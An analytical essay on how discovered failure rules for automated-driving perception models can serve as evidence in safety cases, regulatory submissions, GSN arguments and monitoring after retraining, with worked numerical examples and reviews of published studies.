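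The regulators are right that no amount of inspection before release would remove the uncertainty. But this justifies deployment only if monitoring leads to effective repairs. Although it took place under US rules, Waymo's second recall over closed freeway lanes raises doubts about whether it does. Eriksson's objection is strongest where a manufacturer could have found a condition before release but did not look for it.

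### Where an applicant could submit a discovered rule

The EU regulation does not require manufacturers to extract rules from a perception model. The published summaries of the UN rules, NHTSA's notice and China Daily's report mention no such requirement either, and the three voluntary standards leave the choice of method to the developer. An applicant can still use discovered rules in several places:

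| Framework | Where the rule could go | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| EU regulation | Confidential hazard analysis; reasons for the choice of critical scenarios | Type-approval authority or its technical service |
| UN Regulation 185 | Safety case; root-cause analysis of a collision during testing | National approval authority |
| Chinese standard | Probably the records of simulation, field and road tests | Probably the ministry or testers working for it |
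| US federal practice | Voluntary safety case; answers in a defect investigation | NHTSA, if the company submits the case or the agency investigates |

In the EU, the most natural place for a discovered rule is the hazard analysis. This analysis must cover situations in which the system misinterprets its surroundings, and the regulation allows STPA or any similar suitable method. An entry might read: "The car brakes late for pedestrians when the sun is below 20 degrees and the road is wet; it now limits its speed to 40 km/h in these conditions." The assessor can test that claim on a track. A statement that the network "relies on contrast" would be harder to use, because assessors evaluate what the vehicle does.

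Manufacturers may hesitate to include such an entry because it shows the authority where to test. Leaving it out is also risky, because in the EU the manufacturer must keep its analysis for ten years after production ends, and the authority can still inspect it after approval. If cars later hit pedestrians in low sun, investigators could compare what the company's engineers had found with what the company had told the authority.

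## What discovered rules can support in a safety case

A discovered rule can support some claims in a safety case much more strongly than others. For example, a rule about low sun on wet roads can be strong evidence that a detector has a weakness but almost no evidence that the car is safe.

### Five claims

The table lists five claims that a manufacturer might make, from the weakest to the strongest.

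| Claim | Can discovered rules support it? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| This condition degrades the model | Yes | An intervention, scored on fresh data |
| The search for conditions was systematic | Partly | A record of the whole search, including the candidates it rejected |
| The developers have mitigated the known conditions | Partly, by defining the tests | Results from the modified vehicle |
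| No important condition is missing | No, but a new rule can refute it | Failure data from ordinary driving, and monitoring after release |
| The vehicle is acceptably safe | No | The rest of the safety case |

A failure rule is a claim that a condition degrades the model, so the assessor mainly has to check the intervention and the held-out data behind it. To judge whether a missed pedestrian would make the car behave dangerously, the assessor also needs the rest of the five-premise inference from model to vehicle.

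A list of rules is a poor record of a search because it omits everything the search tried and rejected. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* states that it has no absolute measure of coverage, since it aims to find scenarios nobody knows about. Engineers can partly measure coverage by planting flaws. Suppose they train 20 versions of a detector, each with a different hidden flaw, and the search finds 17. The 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 62% to 97%. This estimate applies only to flaws like the planted ones, so a search that reliably finds the effects of biased labels may still miss those of a dirty lens.

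For mitigation, engineers use the rule to decide where to test, and the tests supply the evidence. The remedy can also fail. Suppose the car now slows down when it recognises low sun on a wet road, and slowing down prevents every collision, but the car recognises these conditions only 95% of the time. If it fails to stop in 29% of the encounters where it does not recognise them, it still fails in 0.05 × 29%, or 1.45%, of all encounters in these conditions. Engineers who retested only the encounters in which the car slowed down would see no failures.

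Discovered rules cannot show that a manufacturer's list of triggering conditions is complete, however many rules there are. Finding a twentieth rule may mean that the search works well or that many more remain to be found, and estimating completeness statistically requires failures from ordinary driving. But a single rule can be strong evidence that the list is incomplete. If an assessor needs only an afternoon to find a triggering condition that is not on the list, the list was probably far from complete.

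Discovered rules are furthest from supporting the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe. Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, in *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, summarise an expert seminar held in April 2024. They point out that safety is a property of a system, so a "safety metric" for a machine-learning component is a contradiction in terms. A car whose perception had no triggering conditions could still hit someone if its brakes failed.

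### One rule in goal structuring notation

Engineers often draw safety arguments in goal structuring notation (GSN), where claims are "goals" and items of evidence are "solutions". A "strategy" explains how smaller goals together support a larger one. Engineers record what they take as given in "context" and "assumption" boxes.

Suppose a manufacturer has found the low-sun rule and now limits the car to 40 km/h in those conditions. Further tests found no failures with the sun above 22 degrees, so the limit applies below 25 degrees to leave a margin. The argument might look like this, with invented figures:

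| Element | Content | Rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Goal 1 | In low sun on a wet road, the car fails to stop for a pedestrian in at most 0.5% of encounters | Strategy 1 |
| Context 1 | Detector version 4.2; sun below 25 degrees; speeds and distances within the ODD | – |
| Assumption 1 | The brakes work as designed | Another part of the safety case |
| Strategy 1 | Add the failures when the car does not slow down to the failures when it does | Goals 2, 3 and 4 |
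| Goal 2 | The car does not slow down in at most 0.5% of encounters | Solution 1: road and track report, 820 encounters, slowed down in all |
| Goal 3 | When it does not slow down, it fails to stop in at most 37% of encounters | Solution 2: simulation report, 58 failures in 200 runs |
| Goal 4 | When it slows down, it fails to stop in at most 0.3% of encounters | Solution 3: simulation report, 1,370 runs without a failure; Solution 4: track report on a sample of these runs |

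The strategy works because 0.5% × 37% + 0.3% is 0.485%, just within the limit. Each of the three bounds holds with about 98.3% confidence, so all three hold at once with at least 95% confidence. If the manufacturer had set each bound at 95%, about 600 encounters and 1,000 simulated runs would have been enough for goals 2 and 4, but the combined confidence could have been as low as 85%.

A report that the car passed 1,370 runs is not enough by itself. Hawkins and colleagues also ask for arguments that the tests cover the requirement, that the testers worked in a trustworthy way, and that the test platform represents the real system. The last argument is probably the hardest to make here, because goal 4 relies on simulated glare and simulated water.

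Developers can also easily attach evidence to the wrong goal. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework*, the robot's safety requirement is zero collisions, and the planned evidence includes a log of simulated collisions and a list of newly found hazardous scenarios. These documents support the claim that the team searched for failures, but they count against the claim of zero collisions until the team has improved the robot and retested it.

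### Challenges from an assessor

Assessors look for "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be false or its support inadequate. They often begin with "unless". For example, a drone's battery charge is sufficient for the flight, unless the battery monitor is uncalibrated. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, sorted the defeaters they found into seven kinds. Their material was limited to six safety arguments from ten papers, but the categories make a useful checklist. Applied to the low-sun argument, they suggest challenges such as these:

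| Kind of defeater | Challenge | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Logical fallacy | Nobody saw a failure above 22 degrees, but how often did anyone look? | Report the number of runs at each angle |
| Operating context | Worn wipers leave streaks that scatter sunlight | Repeat the tests with worn wipers |
| Validity of evidence | The tests count collisions and ignore near misses | Report the distance left when the car stopped |
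| Requirements | Does "wet" include a damp road? | Define it by water depth and test both sides of the limit |
| Structure | Glare may blind the function that recognises low sun as well as the detector | Calculate the sun's position from the time, location and heading |
| Attack | Someone could falsify the satellite position used in that calculation | Slow down if the position is uncertain, and refer to the cybersecurity analysis |
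| Uncertainty | These scenes may contain another cause of misses that no test has reproduced | No complete answer; monitor late braking after release |

The structural challenge undermines the calculation most. If the car fails to slow down mainly in the strongest glare, it might fail to stop in 80% of those encounters instead of 37%. The total would then be 0.5% × 80% + 0.3% = 0.7%, which exceeds the limit even though no individual test result has changed.

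Gohar and colleagues warn that a fixed list of categories can limit reviewers' creativity. An assessor who knows the roads where the car will drive may think of something that fits none of the seven.

### A safety case built from fuzzy rules

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* goes further than most work on readable rules by using them to calculate a bound on crashes. The team ran YOLOv5x6, a publicly available object detector, on street images from the BDD100K dataset and recorded where it made errors. They learned the rules from 6,127 images and validated them on 2,626. Each image had labels for the weather, type of scene and time of day, and software added five measures of image quality, including brightness, contrast and blur.

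The method sorts images into groups around typical examples, called prototypes. An image belongs to a group to a certain degree:

membership = 1 / (1 + d² / σ²)

Here d is the distance between the image's conditions and those of the prototype, and σ describes the spread of the group. An image at distance σ has a membership of 0.5, and one at 3σ has 0.1. An image that isn't close to any existing prototype starts a new group. Each group gives one rule, which predicts whether the detector will be reliable or unreliable in conditions that resemble the prototype. The team obtained ten rules, two of which predicted unreliable perception. The prototypes for those two were a dark city street on a clear night and a city street on an overcast day.

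**Excluding conditions from the ODD.** The team then wrote an ODD in ISO 34503 format. It allows clear, snowy, overcast and partly cloudy weather on city streets and highways at any time of day. Two conditional statements exclude the unreliable groups. For instance, the car may not drive on city streets on a clear night when brightness is 18.167, contrast is 2.18 and clearness is 0.12.

Taken literally, this excludes a single point, so the car could drive if the brightness were 18.2. Developers would have to turn the point into a range, and the width of that range would determine how much risk they remove and how often the car is unavailable. The team also assumed the car has a monitor that detects when it has left this ODD.

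**From rules to a bound.** The safety case covers one scenario, a stopped car ahead. It follows a template by Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, who observed that published safety cases often had a crash limit at the top and a detection rate at the bottom, with no calculation connecting the two. Their template connects them by multiplying how often the scenario occurs, how often perception fails in a dangerous way, and how often that failure ends in a crash. Only the lowest claims rest on test data, and everything above them follows by arithmetic. The fuzzy-rule team calculated:

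| Quantity | How the team obtained it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of hazardous misses | Miss rate in each of the eight reliable groups × that group's share of images, added up | 0.232 |
| Stopped cars per image | One every 500 metres, at 40 km/h and ten images a second | 0.0022 |
| Crashes per hazardous miss | Assumed | 1 |
| **Crashes per image** | Product of the three | **0.00051** |

The team set no acceptance limit and left the judgement to a safety expert, who would have to reject this result. At 1.11 metres per image, 0.00051 crashes per image is one crash every 2.2 kilometres, or about every three minutes. Abbaspour and colleagues give an example target of one undesired event per million kilometres, which is more than 400,000 times stricter.

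The calculation overstates how often the car would crash because it treats every missed stopped car as a crash. The team reports that the tracker loses a car only after nine consecutive misses, and that a crash requires five more. A less pessimistic bound would need video, because the data set consists of separate images, which cannot be used to measure how often 14 misses occur in a row.

Other assumptions make the bound too low. The formula for the miss rate divides by all the images in a group, including any with no car ahead, and the team then multiplies by how often stopped cars occur, which counts their rarity twice. If only a quarter of the images showed a car in the relevant area, the miss rate per car would be four times as high. The team also assumed that it had covered every dangerous pattern of errors in the scenario, but discovered rules cannot support that claim. Another assumption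 in the template is that all other components work as designed.

The 23% miss rate is also hard to reconcile with the validation images, in which hazardous misses occurred about 0.5% of the time. Even a 0.5% miss rate would give one crash per 100 kilometres, a rate 10,000 times the example target. An assessor would ask for an explanation first.

The rules were also tested as a monitor that runs alongside the detector and predicts its errors, using validation images inside the ODD. This fuzzy monitor detected none of the hazardous misses and raised false alarms in 3.2% of images. A neural-network monitor detected most of the hazardous misses but raised false alarms in 77% of images. For errors of any kind, the fuzzy monitor detected those in 1.75% of images and overlooked those in 39.7%.

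The team attributes the low detection rate to the ODD, which had already excluded the worst conditions and left little to gain. This explanation is unconvincing because about 40% of the remaining images still contained an error. The comparison between monitors is also imprecise, since detected and overlooked errors should add up to the same total for every monitor, but the totals range from 40% to 47% of images.

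The safety case is still useful as a demonstration because it states every factor and most of its assumptions, which lets a reader work out what is wrong with the result. The claim that the detector "performs reliably in suitable conditions" would have hidden the factors, the assumptions and the problems.

### Trusting the tools

Language models now write captions, summarise them into rules and edit the images that test those rules, and they make mistakes at each step. Omissions from captions matter much more than false details. Engineers who use a simulator to add a shadow that a caption falsely reported will find no effect and lose an hour. But if the captions never mention glare, nobody tests for it, and no later step reveals the omission.

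Once engineers have confirmed a rule in a validated simulator and on a track, it no longer matters how they found it. Tool errors are therefore a minor threat to the claim that a condition degrades the model, unless an image editor supplied the only confirmation, but they seriously threaten the claim that the search was systematic. In the method by Zablocki and colleagues, an image generator, a captioning model and a language model must each preserve a condition before anyone tests it. If each preserved 90% of the relevant conditions that reached it, only 73% (0.9³) would be tested.

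ISO 26262 already requires developers to consider whether a software tool could introduce an error or fail to detect one, and how likely they are to notice if it does. If they could easily miss the error, they have to qualify the tool, which means providing evidence that it is reliable.

Mahawatta Dona, Rokanas and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems*, propose a way to produce such evidence. Their procedure treats the model as a black box and tests it before deployment on images whose contents people have recorded. The team selected 1,000 daytime images from Boston and asked three models to list the cars, pedestrians, traffic lights and other relevant objects on the road. Software then compared each list with the human labels, allowing for synonyms:

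error rate = (invented objects + overlooked objects) / all objects in either list

For example, if the road contains two cars and a pedestrian and the model lists three cars, the list has one extra car and is missing the pedestrian. Counting each matched car once, there are two errors among four objects, so the error rate is 2/4, or 50%.

| | LLaVA | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with a perfect list | 7.8% | 22.9% | 28.7% |
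| Average error rate | 73.3% | 50.8% | 41.0% |
| Invented objects | 1,418 | 154 | 252 |
| Overlooked objects | 2,862 | 2,123 | 1,591 |

All three models missed more objects than they hallucinated, and GPT-4o missed nearly 14 for every one it hallucinated. Missing objects is the worse error for rule discovery. Newer models have replaced these three, so the procedure is more useful than the scores.

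The procedure ranks models but does not set an error rate at which one would qualify. The test images must also match the tool's intended use, so daytime images without bad weather cannot qualify a captioning model for finding rules about rain or darkness. Two annotators each labelled half the images and then checked the other's labels. Their perfect agreement is weaker evidence of accurate labels than agreement between independent labels would be, because a person checking an existing label can easily overlook an object the first annotator missed.

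Mahawatta Dona and colleagues also tested whether models can check their own output. LLaVA described each image five times, and GPT-4o judged whether the first description agreed with the other four. This check accepted only 62 of 1,000 descriptions, of which 57 were correct, and rejected 633 correct ones. These counts evidently use a looser definition of "correct" than the main test, in which LLaVA produced only 78 perfect lists. A team using this filter would discard nearly all its correct descriptions, along with any conditions they mentioned.

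Using a second model as a critic may help. *A Local Agentic AI Framework* used different models to write and criticise scenarios after a model showed confirmation bias when reviewing its own work. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) gives a language model written rules for hazard analysis. The model must state its confidence and evidence for each hazard, flag every cited standard for checking, and never present its analysis as ready for certification. These rules make a reviewer's work easier, but a model can break them, just as the scenario generator sometimes exceeded its limit of ten obstacles. The experts at the 2024 seminar also warned against blind reliance on AI-based safety analysis.

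### After retraining

A discovered rule describes a weakness in one version of one model. Retraining can remove that weakness, move its boundary or create a new weakness elsewhere, so the evidence behind the rule does not automatically apply to the retrained model. Some of the evidence can still apply because it concerns the road or the vehicle rather than the network.

| Evidence | After the detector is retrained |
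|---|---|
| How often low sun and wet roads coincide with pedestrians | Keep, if the ODD and routes are the same |
| Braking distances on wet roads | Keep, if the brakes, tyres and their control software are the same |
| Miss rate under the rule's conditions | Measure again |
| Sun angle at which the misses stop | Measure again on both sides |
| Response of the tracker and planner to missed detections | Measure again, since the misses may follow a different pattern |
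| Search for further rules | Repeat, since old rules cannot reveal new weaknesses |
| Qualification of the captioning model | Keep, if that model and its use are the same |

After fixing a weakness, developers can turn the rule into a regression test, which they repeat on every new version to check that the fault has not returned. Suppose the current version fails in 2 of 400 crossings in low sun on a wet road, and the next version fails in 9 of the same 400. Eight of the nine failures are new, and one old failure has disappeared. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur only about 4% of the time, so the developers should investigate before release. They should also keep some crossings out of training and replace them from time to time. Otherwise, the network may learn the test scenes without learning to cope with glare.

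A rule can also become a run-time monitor. A car can calculate the sun's angle from the time, its location and its heading, and it can estimate wetness from its rain sensor. It can therefore slow down in dangerous conditions without checking whether the detector has missed anyone. The monitor still works after developers retrain the detector, but it may be too cautious if the weakness has gone or too narrow if it has spread to dry roads. The fuzzy-rule monitor can learn from new images one at a time, so developers can update it without starting again, although they would have to revalidate it.

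Participants in the 2024 seminar thought rule-based monitors were unlikely to be possible for some learned components and could restrict a system too much. They also saw no settled way to decide whether to trust the monitor or the network when they disagree. Slowing down when they disagree avoids part of this problem, because the car does not have to decide whether a pedestrian is there.

Frequent updates are a problem for the whole safety case. Troubitsyna and colleagues call for safety cases that developers can re-evaluate automatically as evidence changes, but note that tools for this are difficult to build because the structure of safety cases is not standardised. In the low-sun example, software could at least mark goals 2, 3 and 4 as unsupported as soon as the detector's version number no longer matches the one in the context box.

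### Explanations as evidence

Experts disagree about whether an explanation of a model belongs in a safety case. Supporters argue that explanations reveal faults that don't show up in averages, such as the misses in low sun on wet roads or the left-lane bias planted in the turning classifier.

Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026), in *Output Type Before Quality*, go further and argue that the standards effectively require causal explanations at some stages. The authors, all from NVIDIA, derived 19 criteria from ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800, ISO 26262 and a guide to machine-learning assurance. For hazard identification, the evidence should contain:

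- a chain from cause to effect
- the size of the effect
- control for other possible causes
- a list of triggering conditions

They then asked whether each explanation method's output could meet the criteria even in principle. SHAP, which ranks features by importance, cannot provide a chain of causes however well engineers apply it, because a ranking does not show what causes what. A causal model, a diagram of causes and effects with estimated strengths, can meet all four criteria. Counterfactual explanations scored 3 out of 8 points for hazard identification.

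The authors assigned these scores themselves and read "cause" in the standards in a strict sense that requires interventions. They acknowledge that other readings would favour causal methods less.

The experiment by Priyadershi and colleagues also shows that a method can produce the right kind of output and still miss effects. They altered 1,996 driving clips in seven ways, including changes in brightness, fog and motion blur, and measured how far a driving model's planned path moved. The causal model they fitted to the results found only three of the seven effects at their strictest setting, while a simple comparison of altered and unaltered clips found all seven. They class this comparison as correlational, but it was effectively an intervention because they had made the alterations themselves.

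Sceptics would see this as support for testing behaviour and leaving explanations out. Much of their case concerns post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after a model is trained. Hatherley et al. (2025), in *Data over dialogue*, argue that such explanations add another layer of uncertainty to the evaluation of medical AI. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) defends them but lists objections, including that they may merely rationalise a model's outputs and may even increase the safety risks they should reduce. It also cites Cynthia Rudin's argument that a completely faithful explanation would be identical to the model, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) adds that different algorithms tend to give widely different explanations.

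These objections apply less to a failure rule than to an explanation of a single decision. A failure rule can be reported with its error rate, since a precision of 60% means that the rule is wrong in 40% of matching cases. An assessor can also check the rule's predictions without trusting the method that produced it. If two methods produce different rules, engineers can test both.

Discovered rules can still create false confidence. A safety case with 26 clearly worded rules looks as if someone understands the network, even if those rules account for a small share of its failures. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) makes the related argument that, in science, a reliable model and a faithful explanation of it can together suggest hypotheses about the world but cannot establish them without outside corroboration.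 For a car, that corroboration comes from vehicle tests and road data.

An assessor can test the argument by removing the explanation of why the detector misses pedestrians in low sun. The 1,370 simulated crossings and the track report would still support the claim that the car stops, but the explanation would support almost nothing without them. Discovered rules therefore belong mainly in the part of the safety case that justifies the choice of tests. They are valuable there because behavioural testing alone gives no reason to test low sun and wet roads together.

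Regulators and engineers have not agreed on how much explanation to require. Participants in the 2024 seminar considered explainability essential for trust and efficient development, but they found no consensus on minimum requirements. They also noted that engineers, accident investigators and the public need different explanations. A failure rule with its test results would suit an engineer, while an investigator would also need to know whether the rule applied at the time of the crash.
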